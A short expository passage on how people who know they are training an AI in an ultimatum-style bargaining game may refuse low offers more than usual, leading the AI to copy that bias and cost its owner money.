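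People who know they are training an AI may therefore lead it to overestimate how often people refuse. An AI that copies them would turn down offers that the same people would accept in ordinary life. Its owner might benefit if proposers know it refuses low offers and offer more, but would lose money whenever it refuses an offer from a proposer who doesn't know. A record of who accepted or refused $2 doesn't show which kind of proposer the AI will face, so developers who want a model to refuse for the sake of better offers would have to supply that information themselves.
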